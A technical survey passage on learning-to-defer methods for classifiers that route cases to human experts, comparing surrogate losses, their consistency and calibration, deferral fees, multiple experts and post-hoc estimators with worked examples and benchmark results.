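The original method also limits how far the classifier can adapt. Madras and colleagues found it helpful to stop the rejector's gradient from reaching the classifier, so that the classifier remained a good predictor on its own. Mozannar and Sontag observe that the classifier then trains with plain cross-entropy, as if there were no expert, so joint training loses its main benefit.

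In the 2023 tests with the three-layer network, the mixture-of-experts system scored 55.0% with expert 5. The system would get the same score by deferring every input to that expert, which is the behavior the entropy comparison predicts for a classifier that is seldom confident. But on artificial data where some pair of linear functions could classify and defer without error, the mixture-of-experts loss reached 99.2%, and the Mozannar–Sontag surrogate only 89.1%. The surrogate's consistency proof does not cover a search limited to linear functions.

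## Why a consistent loss can still train a poor router

Consistency guarantees only that the right choice has the highest score at the optimum. That score may be only slightly higher than the others, the scores may not be usable as probabilities, and a search limited to linear functions or small networks may not find the best system. The Mozannar–Sontag surrogate has had all three problems. Researchers have found fixes, but most involve a trade-off.

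### A fee for consulting the expert

Mozannar and Sontag set the fee for deferring to zero in most of their analysis. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the fee is positive, a network trained with their loss can underfit, failing to fit even its training data.

Write f for the fee, and let an error cost 1 whoever makes it. The highest possible cost is then 1 + f, for paying the expert and getting a wrong answer. Narasimhan and colleagues use this figure as the maximum on every example. The cost margin is 1 + f for the correct label and f for each wrong label. For deferral it is 1 if the expert is right and 0 if not. With these weights, the general surrogate becomes

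loss = −log p_y − f Σ_i log p_i − [m = y] log p_defer,

where the sum runs over all K labels. The middle term vanishes when f is 0. When f is positive, it acts as label smoothing, a technique that spreads part of the training target evenly over all labels. Designers normally use a little of it to keep a classifier from becoming overconfident. Here the fee sets the amount, and the effect grows with the number of labels.

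The optimum again gives each choice a score proportional to its expected margin. On an input where the expert is always wrong, this means

p_i = (P(Y = i | x) + f) / (1 + K f), p_defer = 0.

If the correct label is certain and the fee is 0.1, the optimal scores are:

| Number of classes | True class | Each rival | All rivals together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.077 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.050 | 0.45 |
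| 100 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.99 |

Without a fee, the true class would get 1 and every rival 0. The ranking is correct in every row, so the loss is still consistent. But with 100 classes the gap between the true class and a rival is only 0.09, and Narasimhan and colleagues argue that a network trained on a finite sample can easily reverse their order.

The fee leaves only a weak incentive to learn the label. With 100 classes and a fee of 0.1, a network that gives every label the same score has a loss of 50.7 on such an example, and a network with the optimal scores has a loss of 49.1, which is only about 3% lower. With no fee, learning the label perfectly would reduce the loss from 4.6 to 0.

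Narasimhan and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-8, on CIFAR-100 with the larger ResNet-32 as its expert, and varied the fee for deferring from 0 to 1. Training accuracy dropped significantly once there was a fee, and the network's predictions became steadily more spread out as the fee rose. In further tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, systems trained with high fees did worse than the same base model trained with ordinary cross-entropy and without the option to defer.

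These experiments overstate the problem for the original loss. Mozannar and Sontag take the maximum cost separately for each example, as Mozannar pointed out to Narasimhan and colleagues. When the expert is right, the maximum is 1, the cost of a wrong label, so wrong labels get no weight and the smoothing disappears. When the expert is wrong, the smoothing remains in full, and those are the examples on which the system most needs its classifier. For an expert who is right half the time, with 100 classes and a fee of 0.1, replacing the constant maximum with the per-example one raises the optimal score for a label that is certain from 0.096 to 0.16, which is still far below 1.

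The smoothing arises because an expert's error plus the fee costs more than the model's own error. Without the extra f on every label, the weight on deferral would be negative for those examples. The variant loss that gives wrong labels no weight avoids a negative weight by keeping the cost of deferring at or below 1. With a fee of 0.1, the designer would have to count an expert's error as at most 0.9. Narasimhan and colleagues prefer to train with no fee and add it afterwards. They also mention an older loss by Lee, Lin and Wahba (2004) whose gap between the best label and its rivals does not shrink as labels are added. That loss is awkward to train because it is not differentiable everywhere and requires the scores to sum to zero.

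### Accuracies above 100%

Even without a fee, the scores can mislead when read as probabilities. The designer estimates the expert's accuracy as p / (1 − p), where p is the deferral score, and this estimate exceeds 100% when p is above 0.5. Near p = 0.5, the formula also multiplies any error in the score by about four.

Verma and Nalisnick measured this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right on 75% of images from five classes and at chance level on the rest. The trained network implied an expert accuracy above 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Capping those values at 100% made them valid but left the estimates overconfident. The expected calibration error (the average gap between the stated probability and the actual rate of success) was 7.58%. Using the deferral score itself as the accuracy estimate was much worse, with errors of 37% to 39% in two tests with a useful expert.

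A router can still make good decisions when its probabilities are invalid. The router compares the deferral score with the label scores, and an implied accuracy of 150% sends the case to the expert just as 100% would. The error matters if a hospital wants to tell a doctor how likely the second opinion is to be wrong, or if the designer wants to subtract a fee from the expert's estimated accuracy after training.

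Verma and Nalisnick's repair is to replace the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions, one for each label and one for whether the expert is right. This is a *one-versus-all* loss. Each score g_i goes through a sigmoid function, s_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−g_i)), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1 without reference to the other scores. The loss is

loss = −log s_y − Σ_{i≠y} log(1 − s_i) − [m = y] log s_defer − [m ≠ y] log(1 − s_defer),

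where the sum covers the wrong labels. Each question has its own log loss, which is lowest at the true probability. At the optimum, s_i is therefore P(Y = i | x) and s_defer is q. For labels with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and an expert who is right 60% of the time, the four scores are simply 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The largest score still marks the best choice, so the loss is consistent.

In the same CIFAR-10 test, the one-versus-all loss reduced the calibration error to 3.01%. It also gave better calibration on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 skin lesion images, where the simulated expert had 74% accuracy and access to patient details that the classifier lacked. Verma and Nalisnick measured the distance between the distributions of predicted and true expert error, which was 8.0 for the one-versus-all loss and 26.7 for the softmax loss. Compared with the softmax loss, the one-versus-all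 loss gave competitive system accuracy on skin lesions and higher accuracy on hate speech and galaxy images.

The drawback is that the label scores no longer have to add up to 1. Two labels can both score 0.7, so the system has no proper distribution over labels to compare with the expert's accuracy. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-versus-all classifiers may do badly when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

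Narasimhan and colleagues extended the one-versus-all loss to cover fees and found that a fee caused similar underfitting. The shrinking gap cannot explain it here, because when the label is certain and the fee is 0.1, their formula gives an optimal score of 1 for the true class and 0.09 for each other class, however many classes there are. The more likely cause is the extra weight that both losses put on every wrong label.

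*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar et al., 2023) argues that the invalid probabilities come from the symmetry of the loss, not from the softmax. It proves that the problem affects every loss that applies one symmetric multi-class loss to all K + 1 choices, where symmetric means that swapping two choices only swaps their losses. The label probabilities add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy, q, is a separate number between 0 and 1. If the loss treats deferral as one more label, the model learns all these quantities divided by 1 + q. Reversing that division gives an estimate of q with no upper limit, so it can exceed 1. Verma and Nalisnick's loss avoids this because it handles the question about the expert differently from the questions about the labels.

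Cao and colleagues therefore kept the softmax for the labels and gave the expert a formula of its own. Let R be the sum of exp(g_i) over all labels except the one with the top score. The estimated accuracy of the expert is

u = exp(g_defer) / (exp(g_defer) + R).

This always lies between 0 and 1. The top label's probability has the same form, exp(g_top) / (exp(g_top) + R), so whichever of the two has the higher score also has the higher probability. The router can compare scores as before. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for the labels plus a log loss for the expert:

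loss = −log p_y − [m = y] log u − [m ≠ y] log(1 − u).

They tested it on CIFAR-100 with an expert who was right 75% of the time on 60 of the classes and guessed on the others. All figures are percentages:

| Loss | System error | Cases kept | Calibration error | System error if at most 10% of cases can be deferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mozannar–Sontag | 24.1 | 60.3 | 18.7 | 42.3 |
| One-versus-all | 22.8 | 79.8 | 6.1 | 27.2 |
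| Asymmetric softmax | 22.5 | 92.6 | 5.6 | 22.5 |

The losses differ little in system error but much more in how often the system consults the expert. When the expert was right 94% of the time on those classes, the Mozannar–Sontag loss had a slightly lower error than the other two. With the asymmetric loss, the system deferred 7% of cases, while with the Mozannar–Sontag loss it deferred 40% and performed somewhat worse. The training objective contained no fee for consulting the expert, so none of the losses directly discouraged consultations. On ImageNet-16H, a set of distorted images labelled by people, the asymmetric loss reduced system error from 15.1% to 12.6% and calibration error from 22.9% to 8.1%.

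### Perfect systems that training misses

The failure on linear data has a different cause. Even when a set of functions, such as all linear classifiers and rejectors, contains a system that makes no errors, minimising the 2020 Mozannar–Sontag loss over that set can return a system that does make errors. A loss is *realizable-consistent* for a set of functions if minimising it over the set yields a zero-error system whenever the set contains one. Neither ordinary consistency nor realizable consistency implies the other. Mozannar and colleagues prove that the Mozannar–Sontag loss, though consistent in the ordinary sense, is not realizable-consistent.

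Multiplying all the scores of a perfect linear system by a large number leaves its decisions unchanged but moves its softmax outputs towards 0 and 1. On a case that the system correctly defers, p_defer approaches 1 and p_y, the output for the correct label, approaches 0. The Mozannar–Sontag loss on that case is −log p_y − log p_defer, which grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. With p_defer = 0.98 and p_y = 0.01, the loss is 4.63, well above the minimum of 1.39. A large network may be able to fit the labels of deferred cases as well, but a linear classifier may have to give up accuracy on the cases it keeps to do so.

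The repaired loss of Mozannar and colleagues adds the two scores before taking the logarithm. Apart from a constant factor of 2, it is

loss = −log p_y if the expert is wrong,

loss = −log(p_y + p_defer) if the expert is right.

In the example above, the loss is now 0.01. When the expert is right, the network can raise either score, and the loss adds no penalty for failing to fit the label of a case the network defers.

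The proof of realizable consistency has two steps. First, scaling up the perfect system's scores drives its loss to zero on every case, so the lowest achievable loss is zero. Second, whenever a system makes an error, some wrong choice scores at least as high as every right one. There are at most two right choices, the correct label and deferral, so they together have at most two thirds of the total score, and the loss is at least −log(2/3), or about 0.41. A system whose average loss is close to zero must therefore have an error rate close to zero. The argument works for any set of functions that can be scaled, including linear functions and many neural networks.

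This repair gives up convexity. The Mozannar–Sontag loss is convex in the scores, so for linear functions gradient descent reliably finds its minimum, though that minimum may be the wrong system. The repaired loss has the right minimum, but gradient descent may get stuck before reaching it. Some such difficulty is unavoidable, because Mozannar and colleagues show that even when a perfect linear classifier and rejector exist, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair with error noticeably below 50%, unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists think is false. Their proof uses an expert who always answers "0", so the system answers "1" only where the classifier outputs "1" and the rejector doesn't defer. Learning such an overlap of two linear regions was already known to be hard.

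On artificial data in 30 dimensions with a perfect linear solution, gradient descent on the repaired loss came close to zero error, as did an exact but slow search by integer programming, but no other method did. When Mozannar and colleagues added noise so that the best possible error was about 7.5%, the exact search had an error of 11.2%, the repaired loss 17.8% and the Mozannar–Sontag loss 21.4%. On CIFAR-10, with a three-layer network, the repaired loss beat the next best method by 0.8 points on average.

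A classifier trained with the consistent loss can be very poor on the cases it defers, which is a risk if the expert is unavailable. Mozannar and colleagues therefore offer a version of the loss that adds ordinary cross-entropy, with its weight tuned on validation data. They used this version in their experiments on real data, but it loses the consistency guarantee whenever the cross-entropy has any weight.

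They could not determine whether the repaired loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense. In 2024 Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that it is, provided that the cost of deferring is only the expert's error. Their theorem models the expert as a fixed function of the input. It therefore doesn't cover a radiologist who has also seen the patient's records, and who may give different readings of two cases for which the model receives identical inputs.

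For that kind of expert, the repaired loss can still lead the system to answer when it should defer. Suppose two labels are equally likely and the expert is right 60% of the time, whichever label is correct. The expected loss is then a sum of one term per label, each proportional to −0.4 log p_i − 0.6 log(1 − p_i) and lowest at p_i = 0.4. Each label therefore gets 0.4 and deferral gets 0.2, so the system guesses a label and is wrong half the time, although deferring would reduce the error to 40%. On this input, it would defer only to an expert who is right more than two thirds of the time.

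Even with a fixed expert, minimising the loss can make the system choose the less likely label. If label A has a probability of 0.6, label B has 0.4 and the expert always predicts A, the expected loss depends only on p_B and p_A + p_defer. Scores of 0.3 for A, 0.3 for deferral and 0.4 for B minimise it, so the system answers B. The theorem implies that this cannot happen, so its claim for the logarithmic loss looks too strong.

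Another member of the family that Mao, Mohri and Zhong propose does not have this weakness. It replaces the logarithm with a straight line:

loss = 1 − p_y − (1 − c) p_defer,

where c is the cost of deferring on that example. The expected loss is 1 minus a weighted average of the scores, with each label weighted by its probability and deferral by 1 minus its expected cost. The minimum puts the whole score on the choice with the largest weight, which is the Bayes-optimal one. This works for an expert with private information and for costs that include a fee, and wrong labels get no smoothing weight. The loss is also realizable-consistent.

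The drawback is a weak training signal. If the expert is wrong and the correct label has a score of 0.01, the gradient on that label's logit has magnitude 0.0099, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. A network that starts with 100 roughly equal scores therefore learns slowly.

On real data, the choice between these losses has made little difference. Mao, Mohri and Zhong compared them on hate speech, criminal recidivism and CIFAR-10H, a set of images labelled by people. Their best version beat the Mozannar–Sontag loss by 0.5 to 0.6 points on each dataset over three runs, but the standard deviations were about as large or larger. The guarantee of realizable consistency applies only to problems that some system in the set solves perfectly, and probably none of these three is such a problem. Realizable consistency has mattered most for small or linear models on artificial data.

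### Several experts

With J experts, the usual approach adds J deferral choices to the K labels and trains all K + J scores together. The natural extension of the Mozannar–Sontag loss has one term for the correct label and one for each expert who is right. Its optimal scores are the label probabilities and the experts' accuracies, all divided by 1 plus the sum of the accuracies. If the top label has a probability of 0.9 and a single expert is right 80% of the time, their scores are 0.50 and 0.44. Adding 23 copies of that expert lowers the scores to 0.045 and 0.040. The gap between them shrinks by a factor of 11 even though the best decision is the same, much as it shrinks when a fee smooths the labels.

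Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended their repaired family to several experts in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, but their guarantee of realizable consistency no longer covers the logarithmic version. When two experts are both right, the formula gives the correct label's term a weight of −1, so the logarithmic loss can fall without limit as that label's score goes to zero. The linear version still works, and becomes 1 minus the total score of the correct label and all the experts who are right.

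Mao and colleagues tested this loss with two experts, each competent on a different 30% of the classes. On four image datasets, systems trained with it were 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the better of two earlier losses. They also deferred far more often. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the system trained with this loss kept 27% of cases, while those trained with the earlier losses kept 65% and 79%. The test set the deferral cost to zero. With a higher cost, deferring this often could outweigh the gain in accuracy.

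In April 2026, Montreuil and colleagues argued that the shared set of K + J scores is itself the source of these problems. They looked at how each loss distributes its training signal and found a different defect in each:

- The extended Mozannar–Sontag loss multiplies the gradient by 1 plus the number of experts who are right. If six of eight are right, the example counts seven times as much as in ordinary training. Such examples tend to be easy, so training concentrates on cases where the routing decision matters least.
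- PiCCE, a 2026 loss by Liu and colleagues, gives credit only to the highest-scoring expert among those who are right. This removes the multiplication but pushes down the scores of the other correct experts, and a small early lead can become permanent.
- The straight-line loss depends only on the total score of the right choices. A single example therefore contains no information about which correct expert is better, and the signal fades when the total is small.
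- In the asymmetric softmax, each expert's estimated accuracy depends on the label scores through R. Errors in the experts' estimates therefore feed back into the classifier, and with more experts there is more of this interference.

One-versus-all has none of these defects, but its label scores still need not add up to 1.

Montreuil and colleagues propose separating the two tasks completely. A softmax over the K labels gives the label probabilities p, and a separate sigmoid for each expert gives an estimated accuracy u_j. The loss is

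loss = −log p_y − (λ/J) Σ_j ([m_j = y] log u_j + [m_j ≠ y] log(1 − u_j)),

where m_j is expert j's prediction and λ sets the total weight on the experts. The system answers if the highest label probability is at least as large as the highest estimated accuracy, and otherwise defers to the expert with the highest estimate.

The system's error exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate loss. The constant is the larger of 2√2 and √(2J/λ), where J is the number of experts and λ is the total weight the loss gives them. If λ grows in proportion to J, the constant does not depend on the number of experts. If λ stays at 1, the constant for 32 experts is 8, about the same as the 8.1 for the extended Mozannar–Sontag loss. The improvement in the bound therefore depends on increasing λ as experts are added.

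In an artificial test with 24 redundant experts, the separated loss had an excess error of 0.0002, compared with 0.348 for the extended Mozannar–Sontag loss and 0.238 for PiCCE, the best of the older methods. In another, a rare specialist and other experts were right on the same inputs. The separated loss chose the specialist 99.4% of the time and PiCCE never did. Montreuil and colleagues then trained a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 with simulated redundant experts. System accuracy, in per cent, was:

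| Loss | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separated | 91.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| Classifier alone, no deferral | 91.0 | 91.1 | 90.8 |
| PiCCE | 85.8 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 82.7 | 78.3 |
| Straight-line | 70.3 | 70.3 | 70.3 |

With the straight-line loss, the classifier was right on about 10% of images, which is chance level for ten classes, so the system was in effect relying on the experts. The asymmetric softmax did well with one expert in the tests by Cao and colleagues, but here its classifier's accuracy fell from 83% with 8 experts to 68% with 32. On CIFAR-10H, with real human annotators, it fell from 89% with 5 annotators to 47% with 20, while the classifier trained with the separated loss stayed at about 89%.

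The separated loss is the only one in the table that beats a classifier with no experts, and its margin is about one point. On Covertype, a task of predicting forest types with five pretrained models as experts, the system trained with it reached 93.4% accuracy, but its classifier alone reached 94.1%. The loss had trained a good classifier, but the router made the system slightly less accurate than if it had never deferred.

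The stable loss no longer serves the original purpose of joint training. The classifier's part of the loss is plain cross-entropy, with no term that depends on the experts, so it does not push the classifier to specialise where they are weak. The two parts can still influence each other through a shared network, but otherwise the method is close to the older one of comparing confidences. With one expert and λ = 1, the loss is identical to one that Narasimhan and colleagues proposed in 2022 as the first stage of a method that leaves the fee out of training.

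## Post-hoc estimators for deferral

Narasimhan and colleagues leave the fee out of the loss that trains the label scores, because including it makes those scores underfit. They add it afterwards in one of two ways. *Threshold correction* adds the fee to a comparison of two probabilities at test time. *Rejector training* fits a new deferral score for each fee, on top of a frozen base model. Both methods need the expert's predictions on the training examples, but neither uses the expert's prediction on a new input to decide whether to defer it.

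### Threshold correction

The optimal rule compares the model's chance of error with the expert's chance of error plus the fee f. A system that can estimate both chances of error can follow this rule at any fee:

1. Train a network, with no fee in the loss, to estimate the label probabilities π_y(x) and the expert's chance of error ε(x).
2. Leave the network as it is from then on.
3. For each new input, compute 1 − max π_y(x) and ε(x) + f. Answer with the top label if the model's figure is smaller, and defer otherwise.

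Suppose the model's top label has a probability of 0.7, so its chance of error is 0.3, and the expert is wrong on 20% of such inputs. With a fee of 0.05, deferring has an expected loss of 0.25, so the system defers. With a fee of 0.15, the expected loss of deferring rises to 0.35, so the system answers. The decision changes at a fee of 0.10, and changing the fee requires no retraining.

The method depends on good estimates, and neither of the earlier losses gives both. The Mozannar–Sontag loss can imply impossible accuracies for the expert, and the label probabilities from the one-versus-all loss may be poor when there are many labels. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore take one part from each, which gives the one-expert case of the separated loss:

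loss = −log p_y − [m = y] log s − [m ≠ y] log(1 − s).

The sigmoid s estimates the expert's chance of being right, so ε(x) = 1 − s. The paper sets ε(x) equal to s, which conflicts with its own formula for the optimum and would make the best experts look like the worst. One network produces both estimates, unlike in the method of Raghu and colleagues, so what it learns about the expert can affect the features it uses to predict the labels.

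The excess-risk bound limits how much worse the system can be than the Bayes-optimal one. Write e(x) for the expert's true chance of error. The difference in expected loss is at most

(1 + f) × E[Σ_y |P(y | x) − π_y(x)|] + 2 × E[|e(x) − ε(x)|].

If the estimated label probabilities are off by a total of 0.06 on an average input, the expert's estimated error is off by 0.03, and the fee is 0.1, the bound is 0.066 + 0.06 = 0.126. The real difference is usually smaller, because a bad estimate raises the expected loss only when it changes the decision, and then only by the gap between the two options' expected losses. In the example with a fee of 0.05, estimating the expert's error as 0.27 instead of 0.20 would make the system answer when it should defer, raising its expected loss from 0.25 to 0.30.

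Raising the fee from 0 to 1 at most doubles the bound, so the method doesn't underfit the way joint training does when there is a fee. But the bound doesn't guarantee that the estimates are accurate. If the network can't represent the true probabilities, both terms may stay large no matter how much data there is.

### Rejector training

To make the right decision, a system needs to know only which option has the lower expected loss. Rejector training aims at that directly. Its first stage trains a classifier with the Mozannar–Sontag loss at a fee of zero and then freezes the label scores. The second stage fits a single deferral score r(x), and the system defers when r(x) is positive. Using a logistic loss, and with h(x) as the frozen model's answer, the training objective is

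loss = [h(x) ≠ y] log(1 + exp(−r)) + (f + [m ≠ y]) log(1 + exp(r)).

The model's error is the weight on the term that pushes r up, towards deferring. The cost of the expert is the weight on the term that pushes r down, towards answering. With a fee of 0.05, the weights are:

| Training example | Weight towards deferring | Weight towards answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model wrong, expert right | 1 | 0.05 |
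| Both wrong | 1 | 1.05 |
| Both right | 0 | 0.05 |
| Model right, expert wrong | 0 | 1.05 |

The fee appears only in the right-hand column. It cannot flatten the label scores, which no longer change.

If A is the model's chance of error on an input and B is the expected cost of deferring it, the loss is lowest when the sigmoid of r(x) equals A / (A + B). This value exceeds 0.5 exactly when A is larger than B. In the running example, it is 0.3 / 0.55 = 0.545 at a fee of 0.05, so the system defers. At a fee of 0.15, it is 0.3 / 0.65 = 0.46, so the system answers. The result holds for any frozen model, regardless of its accuracy.

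If the fee changes, only the deferral score has to be retrained. Moving the cut-off on the old score doesn't work in general, because the score depends on the ratio of the model's cost to the expert's, while the decision to defer at a given fee depends on the difference between them. For example, a score trained without a fee is 0.6 for an input with error chances of 0.30 for the model and 0.20 for the expert, and also for an input with 0.03 and 0.02. At a fee of 0.05 the system should defer only the first input, but no cut-off can separate the two because their scores are equal.

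The guarantee for rejector training is that the system's excess loss is at most an increasing function of the rejector's excess surrogate loss, plus the amount by which the frozen model's error rate exceeds the lowest possible. The function is zero when the rejector's excess surrogate loss is zero, and the theorem assumes that the deferral cost is always positive. Even with a perfect rejector, the system's loss could be up to 0.05 above optimal if the frozen model makes 5 percentage points more errors than the best possible classifier. The gap may be smaller in practice, since the rejector can send many of the model's mistakes to the expert.

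Narasimhan and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is this dependence on a reliable base model, and that mistakes in the second stage can make it worse. Joint training has had its largest advantage with weak classifiers. Rejector training keeps a little of that advantage because its first stage uses a joint loss. But that stage trains the classifier for the cases it would keep if consultations were free. When there is a fee, the system keeps more cases, including some that the classifier's training emphasized less.

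*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) extends the two-stage scheme to several experts. The predictor is trained with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, and a second-stage function then assigns each input to the most suitable expert. The bounds for this second stage hold for restricted families of functions as well as for all functions. The second-stage losses are also realizable-consistent when the costs are constant.

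### How the two procedures did in tests

Narasimhan and colleagues first experimented on artificial two-dimensional data. One group of points formed two neighbouring clusters and the other formed concentric circles. The base model was limited to straight decision boundaries. The expert could learn curved ones but was trained only on the circles. The researchers varied the fee for deferring from 0 to 0.5 and repeated the experiment 250 times.

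Rejector training matched or beat the Mozannar–Sontag and one-versus-all losses at most deferral rates. Threshold correction did worse than rejector training, as expected, because a linear model cannot estimate the label probabilities well on this data. At high deferral rates, threshold correction still did much better than Chow's rule, which does not account for where the expert fails.

The methods ranked differently on real images, where the experts were again specialists. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a small ResNet-8 could defer to a larger ResNet-56 trained on only half the classes. On ImageNet, a small MobileNet-v2 could defer to an EfficientNet-B0 trained only on dogs. Both post-hoc procedures beat the two joint losses at most deferral rates, and the gains were clearest when the system deferred few cases, as it should when the fee is high. Threshold correction did slightly better than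 rejector training. Narasimhan and colleagues take this as a sign that networks can estimate both probabilities well enough on these benchmarks.

The choice between the procedures therefore depends largely on the base model. If its probabilities are trustworthy, threshold correction is simpler and covers every fee at once. If the model is too simple to estimate probabilities well, fitting the decision directly is safer. The evidence for this is thin. One artificial dataset supports one side, and three image benchmarks, where the difference was small, support the other.

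A second set of tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet used experts trained on all classes, as in an ordinary cascade of a low-compute and a high-compute model. The post-hoc procedures again clearly beat the joint losses, but they matched or only slightly exceeded Chow's rule, which uses only the base model's confidence.

### When the base model's confidence is enough

A cascade that defers whenever the base model's top probability is below a cut-off needs no data on the expert and no second stage. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) works out when this rule is good enough.

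Deferring is worthwhile when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the base model's by more than the fee. Confidence estimates only the base model's chance of being right. Deferring the lowest-confidence inputs first still gives the best possible accuracy at every deferral rate if the expert's advantage over the base model shrinks as confidence rises. The simplest such case is an expert who is equally accurate on every input.

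Deferring the inputs on which the base model is least confident also works when the expert's accuracy falls on difficult inputs, provided it falls more slowly than the base model's. If the base model drops from 90% on easy images to 50% on hard ones and the expert drops from 95% to 80%, deferring gains 5 points on the easy images and 30 on the hard ones, so the low-confidence images are the right ones to defer. The rule fails if the base model is right 60% of the time on one kind of image and the expert 90%, while on another kind the figures are 40% and 45%. It then defers the second kind first, for a gain of 5 points, when deferring the first kind would gain 30.

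Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations in which this happens:

- The expert is a specialist, so low confidence sends it many inputs outside its field.
- Some labels are random. Both models are then at chance level on those inputs, and deferring them wastes money.
- The test data differ from the training data, so the base model's confidence no longer matches its accuracy.

Running the expert to obtain its confidence would solve the problem but defeat the purpose of a cascade, so they trained a small network that takes only the base model's output probabilities as input. It learned to predict one of three things: the difference in correctness (1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the base model is, 0 otherwise), the difference between the probabilities the two models give the true label, or the expert's top probability.

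They tested these rules in all three situations. For the specialist, they used the ImageNet pair of models and varied the share of non-dog images in the expert's training data. For label noise, they gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. For the shift, they cut most CIFAR-100 classes to 50 training images each and tested on a balanced set. The learned rules beat confidence-based deferral in each case, and the specialist gains were largest at low deferral rates. Without the specialist, noise or shift, the learned rules brought little or no gain.

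If the expert's errors are hard to predict from the base model's output, the network learns little more than the expert's average accuracy, and the learned rule reverts to deferring on the base model's confidence. The network can also overfit, even when it is small. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog images, its advantage was harder to predict, and the network trained to predict the difference in correctness overfit with only two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units. A designer with a generalist expert and clean data therefore has little reason to go beyond confidence.

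### Deferral under several constraints

A fee is one way to limit deferral. A hospital might instead have a fixed number of radiologist hours, or require that error rates not differ too much between groups of patients. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) derives the best system under such constraints.

Their method starts from estimated probabilities, like threshold correction. Each of the K + 1 choices gets an accuracy score, which is the label's probability or, for deferral, the expert's chance of being right. Each constraint then gives every choice a second number, the amount that the choice adds to the limited quantity. The optimal system picks the choice with the highest value of

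accuracy score − Σ_i k_i × (contribution to constraint i),

where the multipliers k_i are the same for all inputs.

When consultations are limited, each deferral counts as 1 toward the limit and each label counts as 0. The system then defers when the expert's chance of being right, minus k, is above the top label probability. This is threshold correction with k as the penalty for deferring. If the system can defer at most 10% of cases, the designer only has to find the k at which it defers 10%.

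Fairness constraints change the rule more. Suppose the system makes yes-or-no decisions for two groups of equal size and should say "yes" at about the same rate in both. With k = 0.05, the classifier answers "yes" when the probability of the positive label is above 0.55 for the first group and above 0.45 for the second. The deferral score changes by 0.1 times the probability that the expert would say "yes", down for the first group and up for the second. The system therefore needs to estimate what the expert will say, as well as how often the expert is right.

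A fair classifier and a fair expert can still form an unfair system, depending on which cases go to whom. Charusaie and Samadi therefore estimate the scores first and then derive the classifier and the deferral rule together, instead of fitting a rejector to a frozen classifier. Their method is post-hoc with respect to the scores, not to a finished base model.

They also prove that finding the best deterministic system under a consultation budget is NP-hard in general, because it can amount to a knapsack problem. Letting the system break ties at random removes this difficulty. With one constraint, a simple search can then find the multiplier by solving a one-dimensional equation. With several constraints, their algorithm searches exhaustively over the multipliers.

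Some methods first label every training example "defer" or "keep" and then learn from those labels. Charusaie and Samadi also construct two populations that produce the same labels but need different deferral rules. Using the wrong population's rule raises the expected loss from at most one third to two thirds. The loss in rejector training avoids this problem because it records the model's error and the expert's error separately.

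They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 criminal defendants with real human predictions of reoffending for 1,000 of them. Over ten runs, it produced smaller differences between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods did, but it was not necessarily more accurate when those differences didn't matter. They then used 1.6 million rows of US census survey data to predict income, with a simulated expert who was right for 85% of white and 60% of non-white people. The system stayed within its limits on new data, and its accuracy rose as they loosened them.

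### Density-ratio losses

Threshold correction requires accurate probabilities, and rejector training requires a new run for every fee. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, May 2026) proposes fitting one deferral score and reusing it at many deferral rates.

An "ideal distribution" for a model reweights the data in favour of the examples that the model handles well. It makes the model's average loss small without moving too far from the real data. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that distance, this distribution multiplies the weight of each example by exp(−loss / γ), up to a constant. A lower temperature γ favours low losses more strongly. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 1 for examples the model gets right and 0.135 for those it gets wrong.

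Soen and colleagues build one such distribution for the base model and another for the expert. An input that is relatively more common in the expert's distribution is a good candidate for deferral. To find such inputs, they train a score s(x) to tell the two distributions apart:

loss = exp(−ℓ_model / γ) (s − 1)² + exp(−ℓ_expert / γ) (s + 1)²,

where ℓ_model and ℓ_expert are the losses of the two models on the example. If a and b are the expected weights for the base model and the expert, the best score is (a − b) / (a + b). The system defers when the score is below a threshold, which the designer sets on validation data to get the desired deferral rate.

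One score cannot be exactly right for every fee, for much the same reason as in rejector training. With γ = 0.5, an input that the base model gets right 70% of the time and the expert 80% has a score of −0.055. If those rates are 10% and 20%, the score is −0.163. Deferring reduces the error by 10 percentage points in both cases, so the two inputs should get the same treatment at any given fee. But as the threshold falls, the system stops deferring the 70% input well before the 10% one. Weights based on each input's expected loss would avoid this, but most datasets have only one label per input, too few to estimate those weights.

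Soen and colleagues prove consistency for right-or-wrong losses at a fixed fee and threshold. If the fee is not zero, the base model and the expert need different temperatures. For other losses, their bound contains an extra gap, which disappears when the input fully determines the label. In their experiments, they nevertheless swept the threshold on a single score.

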